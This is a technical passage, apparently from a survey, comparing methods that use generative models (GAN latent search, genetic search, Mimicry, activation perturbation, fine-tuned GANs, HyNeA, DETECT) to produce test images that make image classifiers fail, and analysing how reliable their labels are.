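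L₀ pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, falling from 4.6 when the classifier gives "8" a confidence of 1% to 0.1 at 90%. Without this term, nothing would drive the search towards a failure. The starting vector already has the lowest possible L₁, and minimizing L₂ would only make the image look more like a 3 to the auxiliary classifier.

L₁ keeps the latent vector z near its starting point. Each entry can move by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance. If ε is 0.1, an entry that has moved by 0.25 adds 0.15 to the sum. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search may end at the same image for a given class, whatever the starting vector. z could also drift to values that the generator rarely or never received in training, where its images are less reliable. Because L₁ penalizes distance but doesn't cap it, the search will still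 move z further if that lowers L₀ by enough.

L₂ is meant to keep the image a 3, and it rises when the auxiliary classifier stops classifying it as one. Song and colleagues hypothesise that this classifier makes different mistakes from the one under test, but both learned from much of the same data. Without L₂, only the label given to the generator and the closeness to z⁰ keep the image in its class. Song and colleagues dropped L₂ on MNIST by setting λ₂ to 0, and people still read most of the resulting images as the intended digit. They set λ₂ to 100 for house numbers and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They never ran the same test with and without L₂, so how much it helps is unknown.

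To run the search, a program draws z⁰ at random and sets z equal to it. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each entry of z, and takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss:

z ← z − α · ∂L/∂z

The step size is α. After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 in these experiments, the program generates the final image and keeps it if the classifier returns "8". Otherwise it starts again from a new z⁰. The program doesn't stop when the label first changes, so the remaining steps can keep raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, "8".

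A tester who will accept any wrong answer can replace L₀ with a term that rewards the classifier's highest confidence among the classes other than 3. Song and colleagues also tried combining the latent search with a norm-bounded perturbation, by adding adjustable noise to the finished image, limited to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

They give a theoretical reason to attribute the error to the classifier when its output differs from the requested class. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixel values, whereas a classifier turns those pixels into a few scores. For a single layer of independent random weights, they prove an upper limit on how much each output changes on average when the inputs change slightly. The limit is lower when the layer has few inputs and many outputs, as a generator does. A small latent change should therefore alter the picture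 less than it alters the classifier's scores.

This is weak support for trusting the label. The weights of a trained network aren't independent random numbers, and Song and colleagues say they have not proved the result for non-linear networks. You also can't tell much about an image's class from an average over all pixels, since a three-pixel stroke can turn a "1" into a "7".

The gradient calculation runs backwards from the classifier's output, through the classifier and then the generator, so the tester needs the weights of both. A tester without the classifier's weights could run the search on a substitute classifier, and the resulting images might also fool the target. Song and colleagues made images to fool one digit classifier, had people remove those with wrong labels, and tested the rest on five other classifiers. These misclassified between 5% and 23% of the images made without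 the added noise.

With a diffusion model, the gradient calculation also has to run back through every denoising step. Weissl and colleagues did this with a schedule of 2,500 small updates per test case, adjusting an added network instead of the latent vector. They had to recalculate intermediate results because storing them all takes too much memory.

### Breeding latent vectors

The search that Maryam and colleagues used needs no gradients, only the classifier's confidence in each class. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst in each round and makes new ones by combining and altering the rest. It ranks candidates by a number called the fitness:

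fitness(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

Lower is better here. A positive value means the classifier still returns the expected class, and a negative value means it returns something else.

Suppose the seed is a picture of a dog, and the classifier gives "dog" a confidence of 0.62, "cat" 0.30 and all other classes 0.08 in total. The fitness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. After some changes to the latent vector, "dog" falls to 0.41 and "cat" rises to 0.47. The classifier now returns "cat", the fitness is 0.41 − 0.47 = −0.06, and the search stops. The fitness would also have fallen if the changes had made the image look more like a cat, because the formula uses only the classifier's confidences.

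The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate the seed image, and stop if the classifier already gets it wrong.
2. Make 25 altered copies of the seed's latent vector.
3. Generate an image from each vector and calculate its fitness.
4. If the lowest fitness is below zero, return that image and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
6. Make 15 new vectors from those ten and go back to step 3 with all 25, for at most 250 rounds.

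Each new vector comes from two of the ten survivors. Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation then adds random noise, multiplied by a step size δ, to every entry. Finally, clamping moves any entry outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. Maryam and colleagues took the range from the values they observed for each generator.

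With vectors of four entries, the parents might be (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 3.7) and (0.1, 0.4, −0.7, 3.9). A cut in the middle gives (0.5, −1.2, −0.7, 3.9). Suppose δ is 0.1 and the random noise is (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 1.5). Mutation gives (0.6, −1.25, −0.68, 4.05). If the range runs from −4 to 4, clamping changes the last entry to 4.

The program adapts the step size δ during the search. The ten best vectors always survive, so if the best fitness hasn't changed, none of the 15 new images improved on it. In that case the program doubles δ, which helps the search leave a region where small changes don't improve the fitness. When the best fitness improves, δ returns to its initial value. Maryam and colleagues tried initial values of a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range.

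Doubling can make the step too large. A step that starts at a thousandth of the range is wider than the whole range after ten rounds in a row without improvement. Most entries of a new vector would then land outside the range, and clamping would set them to one end or the other.

Maryam and colleagues found clamping essential for keeping the images valid, but it limits each entry separately, not the vector's overall length. A vector of 100 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length of about 10, while one with every entry at −4 or 4 has a length of 40. Clamping leaves the second vector unchanged, even though the generator would practically never have received such a vector in training. The fitness function also has no term that keeps the vector near its seed, unlike Song and colleagues' loss.

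The search found failures much more often with the larger initial step. With the GAN on MNIST, it found one for 96 of 99 seeds, compared with 8 of 99 at the smaller step. The search took fewer rounds with diffusion models than with GANs, but more time. For teddy bears at the larger step, it averaged 26 rounds with BigGAN, or about 14 seconds of image generation, and 7 rounds with Stable Diffusion, or more than five minutes.

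This search doesn't necessarily need fewer images than random sampling to find each apparent failure. The classifier disagreed with the intended label on 15 of BigGAN's 100 random teddy bears, or about one in seven, while the search generated about 660 images for each failure. On MNIST, the classifier disagreed on one of 100 random images, and the search generated roughly 2,800 images for each failure, although a single random failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The disagreements in the random sample may well include more generator errors, but Maryam and colleagues discarded those images without having people judge them.

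The search does provide a correctly classified seed to compare with each failure. The comparison is most useful when the two images are close together, which the earlier genetic search by Kang and colleagues was designed to ensure. Its fitness is infinite while the classifier's output stays the same. Once the output changes, the fitness becomes the distance in latent space between the new image and the seed, so the search keeps looking for a closer failure after it finds the first one.

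Until a candidate changes the classifier's label, however, all candidates have the same infinite fitness, so nothing guides the search. Kang and colleagues start with much larger noise than Maryam and colleagues do, which makes the label more likely to change early.

They also made use of failed searches by measuring how often a version of the search that targets one particular wrong class succeeded for each pair of digits. They then trained classifiers on data with some of the 0 and 1 labels deliberately mixed up. As the share of mixed-up labels grew, the success rate for that pair rose well before the error rate on the ordinary test set did.

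### Mixing two classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which directs its search toward the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier labels a generated 5 correctly but gives "6" the next highest confidence, Mimicry generates a 6 and mixes some of the 6's features into the 5.

The mixing takes place in StyleGAN's intermediate vectors, which have a separate part for each layer of the generator. If w₀ belongs to the 5 and w₁ to the 6, the new vector for each layer is

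w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁

A weight of κ = 1 keeps the layer from the 5, and κ = 0 replaces it with the layer from the 6. Each layer has its own weight, so a tester mixing a blue car with a white truck could take the colour from the truck and leave the car's shape mostly unchanged.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good sets of weights. Its main objective is to minimise

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ is the classifier's confidence in the original class and p₂ its confidence in the rival. The top of the fraction is smallest when the two are equal, and the bottom favours images for which the two classes together take most of the confidence. A second objective rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones, so that the search doesn't keep trying the same mixture. The rival can change during the search if the classifier's second choice changes.

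With a limit of 15,000 classifications for each image, Weißl and colleagues found that Mimicry took just under 80 seconds on MNIST and almost seven minutes on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the original class had dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7% of Mimicry's results, compared with 59% for SINVAD, the tool by Kang and colleagues. The version of SINVAD in this comparison shrinks its mutations when progress stalls, the reverse of what Maryam and colleagues do. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the earliest point its settings allowed.

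Merabishvili and colleagues simplified the method by replacing the separate weights with a single weight λ, which applies to a chosen set of layers. At λ = 0 the image is the original, and at λ = 1 those layers come entirely from the rival class. This allows a binary search over λ, which halves the remaining interval at each step.

The program first tries λ = 0.5. Suppose the classifier's label has already changed there. The program then tries 0.25, where the label is still the original, and 0.375, where it has changed. At 0.3125 the label is still the original, so it changes somewhere between 0.3125 and 0.375. Ten images are enough to locate the change to within about 0.001.

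Binary search is guaranteed to find the smallest λ that changes the label only if the label changes just once as λ increases. If the label changes back and then changes again, the search may return a larger λ. Merabishvili and colleagues also require the result to stay close to the original image, both in pixel distance and in SSIM, a measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. If no mixture with the first rival class meets these conditions, the program tries the class the classifier ranks next.

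*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a search. It uses a type of VAE to encode a seed image and an image from another class. It then moves the seed's latent vector a set distance towards the other image's vector, at most halfway, and decodes the result. The classifier isn't used until the image is finished. A tester can repeat this with thousands of images from other classes and run the classifier on the results in large batches.

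### First-flip search

The simplest method, also from Merabishvili and colleagues, uses only truncation, the setting ψ that pulls a StyleGAN vector towards the average. The program generates an image at ψ = 1 and checks that the classifier returns the intended class. It then lowers ψ in steps, keeping the latent vector and the generator's random noise fixed, and stops at the first value where the label changes. The program needs only the classifier's final label, not a gradient or a choice of rival class.

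Lower truncation values usually make an image more typical, but they can also cause the classifier to fail. In one example, people rejected the image at ψ = 1 as not showing its class, although the classifier returned the intended label. At ψ = 0.55, people accepted the image, but the classifier no longer returned the intended label. Examples like this are useful, but truncating toward the average can also pull an image away from its class, and then the new label may be right.

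Merabishvili and colleagues call first-flip the most efficient of their methods, but the evidence for this is mixed. They counted how many seeds each method used to produce 25 images with a changed label. On Fashion MNIST, first-flip needed 93 seeds and mixing without truncation needed 431. The two methods hardly differed on MNIST, where they needed 499 and 504 seeds, or on CIFAR-10, where they needed 266 and 275. Mixing needed only 161 seeds on MNIST when the program also adjusted ψ separately for each seed. First-flip does use fewer images per seed, since it tries only a short list of truncation values.

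### Comparing the searches

| Search | What it needs from the classifier | Work per attempt | Images it tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients, and so the weights | 100 to 500 steps, each running forwards and backwards through both networks | Near a random starting image; the classifier may be confidently wrong |
| Genetic search (Maryam and colleagues) | Confidences | Up to 6,250 images | The classifier is often only just wrong; the image may have drifted far from the seed |
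| Mimicry | Confidences | Up to 15,000 classifications | Features of two classes, with the classifier nearly undecided |
| Binary search over one weight | Confidences to choose rivals, then labels | One image per halving, for each rival | Close to the original, just past the change of label |
| First-flip | Labels | One image per truncation value | A more typical version of the seed |

The choice of method often depends on the tester's access to the classifier. A company testing its own classifier has the weights and can use any of these methods. Someone testing a commercial service may receive only a label, and can then use only first-flip or mixing with rival classes chosen by hand.

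The computation each method needs is harder to compare because the methods run on different generators and stop for different reasons. Duan and colleagues allowed Mimicry, SINVAD and their own method 10,000 tests per seed each. On one ImageNet classifier, their method produced 6,137 label changes, Mimicry 5,614 and SINVAD 942. Generating and running 10,000 tests took 54 seconds with their method, 214 with Mimicry and 68 with SINVAD. Their method's images also stayed closest to the seeds, as measured by distances between images inside a separate image-recognition network.

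These counts don't show which method finds the most true failures. Duan and colleagues count every change in the classifier's output, but they say a change is not necessarily an error. For example, an image made by moving a 4 halfway towards a 9 may look like a 9.

The same difficulty affects Mimicry more, because it searches for borderline images. The idea comes from boundary testing of ordinary software. If a bus company charges a child's fare below the age of 16, a tester will try ages 15 and 16, since programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range. Mimicry looks for the edge between two classes, where a small change in the image changes the classifier's answer.

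Mimicry's objective makes this preference explicit. The dog picture with confidences of 0.41 and 0.47 scores 0.06 / 0.88 = 0.07, close to the ideal of 0. A picture that clearly shows a dog but gets 0.05 for "dog" and 0.93 for "cat" is a much more serious failure, and its genetic fitness is an excellent −0.88. Mimicry's objective, however, gives it 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90, close to the worst possible score. The objective is also symmetric about the boundary, so the search may return an image that the classifier still labels correctly.

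The genetic search also often returns images that the classifier gets wrong by a narrow margin, but only because it stops at the first failure it finds. A tester could let it continue towards more confident mistakes, whereas Mimicry's search would turn back towards narrow ones. Mimicry's mixing can also be used with other objectives. For a comparison in their 2026 work on diffusion models, Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with ones that reward confidence in the wrong class and small changes to the image.

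An image near the classifier's boundary between two classes is often near where people would draw that boundary too, at least when the classifier has learned the classes well. Kang and colleagues' search, which also stays as close to the classifier's boundary as it can, produced a digit that could be either a 4 or a 9. To check that such images really are borderline for the classifier, they switched off random sets of its neurons and found that its confidences varied more than five times as much for the generated digits as for ordinary test digits. A bus company's rules set which fare applies at age 16, but no such rule exists for a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, and researchers disagree about whether it has a right label at all.

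## Changing features inside the generator, or retraining it to produce failures

Most of the searches described so far change only the generator's input. A tester can also change the intermediate values the generator computes, or retrain the generator to produce failures without a search. Both methods can produce images that the original generator would not produce from any latent vector. They also make the generator work with values that did not occur in its original training, so it is less certain that the image shows the requested class.

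### Adding a change at every layer

A generator is a chain of layers. If g₁ is the first layer and gₙ the last, the image is

g(z) = gₙ(… g₂(g₁(z)) …)

Each layer takes a block of numbers, called activations, from the layer before and computes a new block. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, search for changes to these activations that make a classifier err. They add a tensor pᵢ, which is a block of numbers of the same shape, to the output of each layer:

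gᵢ′(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σᵢ contains the measured standard deviation of each neuron's activation. Because of this scaling, an entry of 0.5 in pᵢ moves any neuron by half its standard deviation. An unscaled change of 0.5 would be moderate for a neuron that varies between −1 and 1 but very large for one that varies between −0.1 and 0.1. The method also adds a tensor p₀ to the latent vector, so a latent search is the special case in which all the other tensors are zero.

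The program picks a wrong class t at random and lowers the loss

ℓ = max f(x)ⱼ − f(x)ₜ

where f(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j and the maximum runs over all classes. The loss is the gap between the highest score and the target's score, and it reaches zero when the target comes top. As in Song and colleagues' search, the gradient runs back through the classifier and the generator, but here it reaches every layer.

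Nothing in this loss keeps the image in its class. The program therefore limits the total size of the change, which it measures by putting all the entries of all the tensors into one long list and taking the L2 length. If a gradient step makes the list longer than the limit r, the program shrinks the whole list back to length r. It then relaxes the limit a little:

r ← 1.03r + 0.1

The limit starts at 1. It is 1.13 after one step, 1.26 after two, 1.40 after three and 1.69 after five. After k steps it is

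r = (13/3) × 1.03ᵏ − 10/3

or about 2.5 after 10 steps, 15.7 after 50 and 80 after 100. The search tries small changes first and allows large ones only if the small ones fail. A typical search took on the order of 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor. A tester who relaxes the limit more slowly will tend to get smaller changes, but each test will take longer.

### Why early layers change objects and late layers change texture

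The Progressive GAN that Dunn and colleagues used for faces starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles each side until the grid is 512 × 512. One cell of the first grid therefore corresponds to a patch of 128 × 128 pixels in the final image. A change to that first grid can alter the shape of a building, and the later layers then fill in walls, shadows and brickwork to match. A change near the last layer affects a few neighbouring pixels, and hardly any layers remain to build on it.

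*GAN Dissection* (2018) reports what individual neurons respond to in a 14-layer GAN trained on pictures of living rooms. Almost no neurons in the first layer match an object. Many in layers 4 to 7 match objects or parts of objects, and most from layer 10 onwards match materials, edges and colours.

A neuron might be active wherever a tree appears without helping to draw it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested this by switching neurons off and looking at the new image. Switching off the neurons that matched trees changed the trees and left other objects intact.

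In one of Dunn and colleagues' examples, changing features at all layers of the generator turns the classifier's answer from "volcano" to "goldfish", although a person still sees a volcano. The sky darkens, lava erupts and a rocky outcrop appears in the foreground, while the texture of the trees and the cloud changes slightly.

To compare kinds of feature, they restricted the changes to the first, middle or last six of BigGAN's 18 layers. They tested EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary ResNet50, and two ResNet50s that other researchers had adversarially trained, one against L2 and one against L∞ perturbations. The table gives the average size of the change that produced the target label.

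| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained against L2 perturbations | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against L∞ perturbations | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because a change of size 30 in one generator layer isn't equivalent to a change of size 30 in another. The adversarially trained networks withstood changes 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet50 did in the last six layers, but only about a third as large in the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, so it relies more on coarse features, including ones that only happen to occur with a class. The adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on ImageNet (58% and 55%, against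 76% for the ordinary one) may also matter. On MNIST, adversarial training helped against changes in the later layers and made no difference in the earlier ones.

The changes are also larger than they need to be. EfficientNet's average change was 36 when the search could use every layer, but 22 when it could use only the middle six. The search over every layer could have made the same changes to the middle six and left the rest alone, so it evidently missed smaller solutions. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

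### When a changed activation changes the class

Dunn and colleagues turned the method into a testing tool in 2021, with three alterations. They changed only the first six layers, because they wanted features that people can recognise. They required the classifier to be wrong by a margin c, using the loss

L = max f(x)ⱼ − f(x)ₜ + c

where the maximum now leaves out the target and the search succeeds once L is below zero. If the classifier gives "castle" 0.70 and "palace" 0.25, a search for "castle" with a margin of 0.4 stops there, and one with a margin of 0.5 continues. They also dropped the explicit limit on size. The changes start at zero and grow slowly, and they found that the total was still acceptably small when the search succeeded. A test took 0.8 minutes on average.

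The search can also lower this loss by changing the image so that it actually shows the target class. This is more likely when the target is similar to the original class. For example, adding a few battlements can turn a palace into a castle. Dunn and colleagues rely on their 2020 finding that about 80% of tests kept their class. Those tests used random targets and a gradually growing limit. The 2021 tests used similar classes as targets, a required margin and no limit, so the share that kept their class could well be lower.

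A tester can cap the size of the change to get fewer wrong labels, but will also miss some true failures. The changes can also damage an image without turning it into anything else. Many generators contain steps that set negative numbers to zero. On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues added their changes before these steps, because the next layer would otherwise receive negative numbers, which it never received in training.

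### Retraining a GAN against one classifier

Activation perturbation needs a new search for every image. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, instead change the generator's weights, so that afterwards a random latent vector is likely to give a failure straight away. The classifier under test stays fixed. The GAN goes on training as usual, with an extra loss on each generated image. If the tester requested class y and will accept any wrong answer, the extra loss is

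ℓ_attack = f(x)ᵧ − max f(x)ⱼ

where the maximum runs over the classes other than y. Suppose the request was a 3, and the classifier scores "3" at 5 and "8" at 2. The loss is 3. If training brings the scores to 1.5 and 4, it falls to −2.5 and the classifier returns "8".

Simply adding this to the GAN's ordinary loss, which rewards realistic images, severely impairs training. The classifier is right about nearly all real digits, so a change that makes a generated 3 more like the real ones usually also makes it easier to classify. Dunn and colleagues measured the conflict by scaling the two gradients to length 1 and taking their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For random directions in a space this large, the result would rarely be further than 0.001 from zero. In a GAN trained from scratch on both losses, it moved towards −1.

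With only two weights, one loss might change them by (1, 0.1) and the other by (−1, 0.1). The dot product of the gradients, scaled to unit length, is −0.98. The two changes add up to (0, 0.2), so the large changes to the first weight cancel out and only the small changes to the second remain.

Dunn and colleagues used three remedies together:

- **Pretraining.** They trained the GAN on the ordinary loss alone and added the attack only afterwards. The gradients conflicted much less, presumably because realistic images that the classifier gets wrong were now close by.
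- **A product of losses.** They replaced the sum with s(ℓ_ordinary) × s(ℓ_attack), where s(ℓ) = 1 + eˡ if ℓ is zero or less, and 2 + ℓ otherwise. This function levels off as a loss becomes good enough. If the ordinary loss is 0, the attack's gradient has a weight of 2 while the attack loss is 3, but a weight of only 0.1 once that loss has fallen to −3. The generator then gains little by making a wrong answer more wrong.
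- **A random choice of loss.** Even so, the share of misclassified images rose to almost 100% while the images became visibly unrealistic. They therefore used the product at only a fraction μ of the training steps and the ordinary loss at the rest. In most experiments μ was 0.1, so nine steps in ten worked on realism alone.

Dunn and colleagues first targeted a digit classifier that was proven to classify 94.2% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.1. They fine-tuned one GAN to cause each of the ten possible wrong answers and another to cause any wrong answer. They found failures for every pair of intended digit and wrong answer except a 0 classified as a 1. The apparent failures were also more trustworthy after fine-tuning. People saw the intended digit in 80% of them, compared with 66% of those from the same GAN without fine-tuning. An ordinary GAN rarely produces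 an image that a good classifier gets wrong, and when it does, the GAN has often drawn the wrong digit.

The method scales to large images, but their measured quality falls. After at most 40 further training steps, a trained BigGAN produced images that a standard ImageNet classifier got wrong more than 99% of the time. Getting the classifier to predict a chosen wrong class took around 100 steps and worked for just over 10% of images. Meanwhile the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, fell from 70 to 12. The score is high when another classifier gives confident and varied answers, so some of the fall may mean only that the images confuse both classifiers. But people checked labels only in the MNIST experiments, and after such a large fall, some of the ImageNet failures may not show what the tester requested.

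Once the fine-tuning is done, each image takes a single run of the generator. Dunn and colleagues estimate that this is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song and colleagues' search, not counting the fine-tuning. The generator can also adapt when the classifier improves. In each round of one experiment, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the GAN, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier until it got nearly all of them right. After thirty rounds, a newly fine-tuned GAN could still drive the error rate above 80%, whereas the same kind of training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' search from working. But nobody checked the labels in these rounds. If a fifth of the added images had become other digits, as in the main experiment, the classifier was learning from many wrong labels.

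Unlike an ordinary search, fine-tuning can change the generator so that it draws an 8 whenever the tester asks for a 3. The discriminator also receives the label, so it penalizes this mismatch, but the attack loss rewards it. The generator may also produce the same few kinds of failure repeatedly. There is no seed image for comparison, but a tester can make one by giving the original GAN the same latent vector and label.

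AT-GAN, a similar method from another team, replaces the realism loss with a penalty on any difference from the original GAN's image. This should make the generated image more likely to keep its intended class, but it also rules out the larger changes that Dunn and colleagues wanted.

### HyNeA: adapting a diffusion model to each image

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for generating realistic photographs. They are hard to search, partly because random changes soon push the input outside the range the model can handle. Weissl and colleagues calculate that in Maryam and colleagues' genetic search, repeated noise and clamping will more likely than not have pushed a latent vector out of this range by the end of an average ImageNet search.

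Their own method, HyNeA (short for HyperNet Adaptation), leaves the starting noise and the diffusion model's weights alone. It copies some of the model's layers into a second network, the HyperNet, and adds the copy's output to that of the original:

output = F(z) + γ · G(z + φ(c))

F is a frozen layer of the diffusion model, G is its trainable copy, and φ(c) is the classifier's latest output, converted to the shape of the image data. The connecting layers that determine the strength γ start with all their weights at zero, so at first the copy has no effect and the model generates its normal image.

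ControlNet has the same structure, but HyNeA doesn't need ControlNet's collection of matching pictures, because it trains a new copy for every test case. The program generates the complete image, runs the classifier, and adjusts the copy's weights to lower

‖x − x₀‖₂ + (−log f(x)ₜ)

Here x₀ is the original image and f(x)ₜ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong class the tester wants it to predict. The program stops at the first failure. On ImageNet, this took 17 to 25 classifier runs on average, about a hundredth of the full schedule.

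Weissl and colleagues made ten test cases for each of ten ImageNet classes and repeated this with three classifiers. They compared HyNeA with the genetic search and with a version of Mimicry that used HyNeA's objectives. Structural similarity to the original is 1 when the two images are identical.

| ImageNet result, range over three classifiers | HyNeA | Mimicry | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
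| Searches that changed the label | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| New label outside the original top two | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| Structural similarity to the original | 0.74–0.78 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Classifier runs per test | 17–25 | about 2,500 | 282–700 |
| Seconds per test | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |

The genetic search accepts any wrong answer, so its high share of unexpected labels is not a flaw. HyNeA reduces classifier runs much more than it reduces time, because each run requires going back through every denoising step. The smallest learning rates took up to 20 minutes per test, and large ones were quick but visibly spoiled the images.

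HyNeA's advantage in similarity comes from the first part of its loss, the L2 pixel distance, which is now a penalty instead of a limit. This penalizes moving an object, so HyNeA is better suited to keeping the image's class than to finding failures that involve a new position or layout. Some of its failures may have the same cause as those from ordinary pixel perturbations. Testing it on adversarially trained classifiers would help to settle this, but the experiment included none.

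The correct label is least certain in the tests on faces. The diffusion model in those tests doesn't take a requested label as input, so Weissl and colleagues read each attribute from the classifier under test, then search for an image that flips the classifier's output. HyNeA succeeded every time, the genetic search 47% of the time, and Mimicry 1% of the time. They describe the attribute as appearing on or disappearing from the face, but if the glasses really have disappeared, "no glasses" is the correct output. On ImageNet, where the class came from the request, human judges still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's images.

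### Feature-aware test generation

All these methods alter many features together, so even a true failure may not show which change caused it. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, change one feature at a time. Their tool, DETECT, uses the numbers that control each layer of StyleGAN, which StyleGAN derives from its intermediate vector w. Their generator has 9,088 of these numbers, called channels, and each tends to affect one visible property, such as eyebrows, skin colour or the presence of glasses.

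DETECT works as follows:

1. It generates an image and records the classifier's raw score for the class or attribute.
2. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects that score, and keeps the 15 strongest channels in each early or middle layer and the 5 strongest in each late one.
3. It changes each of these channels separately by a fixed amount, in the direction that weakens the classifier's answer, and keeps those that lower the score by more than 40%.
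4. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together, compares the images before and after. For a glasses classifier, it answers whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.
5. If so, the channel counts as relevant to the task. DETECT then looks for the smallest change in it that flips the classifier's answer, and the vision-language model labels the new image.
6. If not, the channel counts as spurious, and the image keeps its old label.

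Without access to gradients, DETECT can change the channels slightly, one at a time, and rerun the classifier after each change. This took 140 seconds, compared with about 6 using gradients, and the channels it found had a much weaker effect.

For the comparison with Mimicry, Chen and colleagues left out the vision-language model and searched for any change of label. On the glasses task, DETECT took 1.3 seconds per test and had a structural similarity of 0.73, compared with 97 seconds and 0.42 for Mimicry. On 78 breeds of dog, DETECT took 3.7 seconds with a similarity of 0.82, compared with 12.3 seconds and 0.16 for Mimicry. Mimicry came closer to the decision boundary of a car detector, perhaps because getting close to it takes broader changes than a single channel can make.

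The full version compared two classifiers that detect glasses with more than 99% accuracy. One was a ResNet50 with all its layers trained on faces, and the other was a vision transformer with only its last layers trained on them. Chen and colleagues count 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels among those that affected the ResNet50. For the transformer, they count 39 relevant and 56 spurious, and conclude that it depends more on irrelevant features such as lighting.

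These counts add up to 104 for the ResNet50 and 95 for the transformer, although only 94 and 60 channels were compared. At least 10 and 35 channels must therefore be on both lists, presumably because the same channel added or removed glasses on some faces and not on others. The overall conclusion still looks sound, since 79% of the individual changed images for the ResNet50 involved a relevant change, and only 33% for the transformer. But a channel that doesn't add or remove glasses on most faces may still do so on others, and DETECT then keeps a label that is now wrong.

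A spurious channel is also not the same as a true failure. Suppose the raw score for glasses falls from 10 to 5.5 when the eyebrows change. That 45% drop is enough for DETECT to report, but the classifier's confidence has only gone from 99.995% to 99.6% and its answer is still right. A developer can learn from such a result what the classifier responds to, but not whether that ever causes an error.

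### Choosing a method for the aim

| Aim | Suitable method | What it needs | Image to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether objects or textures mislead a classifier more | Activation perturbation, one group of layers at a time | Weights of the classifier and generator | The unchanged image |
| Produce failures in bulk, or keep testing a classifier as it improves | Fine-tuned GAN | The same, plus the GAN's discriminator and training images | None, unless the original GAN makes one |
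| Get realistic failures with a chosen wrong answer | HyNeA | Weights of the classifier and a diffusion model; a minute or more per image | The unchanged image |
| Name the feature that sways a classifier | DETECT | A StyleGAN for the subject; for the full version, a vision-language model | The same image with one channel changed |

Changing BigGAN's early layers is the most promising way to get a new position or a different background, since HyNeA penalises both and DETECT can produce either only if a single channel happens to control it. DETECT is the easiest method to use on a classifier whose weights are secret, provided the owner reveals the classifier's scores.

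None of these methods can estimate how often a classifier will fail in use. HyNeA's 100% is the success rate of a search, and a fine-tuned GAN's 99% comes from training the GAN to produce errors. The methods could reach the same figures on a classifier that almost never fails on ordinary photographs.

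## Assigning labels without human judges

A search or a fine-tuned generator can return thousands of apparent failures, and the tester has to find out which are real. The easiest way is to use the requested class as the correct label. If the tester asked for a 3, the label is "3", and nobody has to look at the image.

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) built a test generator on this principle in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*. Their program picks a class, draws a latent vector and passes both to a conditional VAE, which returns an image. If the classifier's output differs from the chosen class, the image and the class together become a test case, unless the latent vector is too close to that of an earlier test case. In a short summary with the same title, Byun and Rayadurgam describe this as "solving the oracle problem by construction".

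That would be true of a generator that always obeyed the request. Real generators don't, and their mistakes collect among the apparent failures.

### What a disagreement is worth

Let g be the share of generated images that do not show the requested class, and call these off-request images. Let e be the classifier's error rate on the other images. Suppose for now that the classifier disagrees with the request on every off-request image. By Bayes' rule, the share of apparent failures that are true is

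(1 − g)e / ((1 − g)e + g)

If g = 5%, then 50 of 1,000 generated images do not match the request, and all 50 become apparent failures. If the classifier gets 1% of the other 950 wrong, that adds nine or ten true failures, so only 16% of the apparent failures are true. If it gets 20% wrong, there are 190 true failures and the same 50 false ones, and the share rises to 79%.

| Off-request images (g) | Classifier error 1% | Classifier error 5% | Classifier error 20% |
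|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 5% | 16% | 49% | 79% |
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 44% |

A better classifier therefore makes this oracle worse, because improving the classifier removes true failures but not the generator's mistakes. True failures outnumber false ones only if e is larger than g/(1 − g), which for small g means that the generator must be wrong less often than the classifier. Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier experiment of theirs that fits this pattern, in which the failures found were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor.

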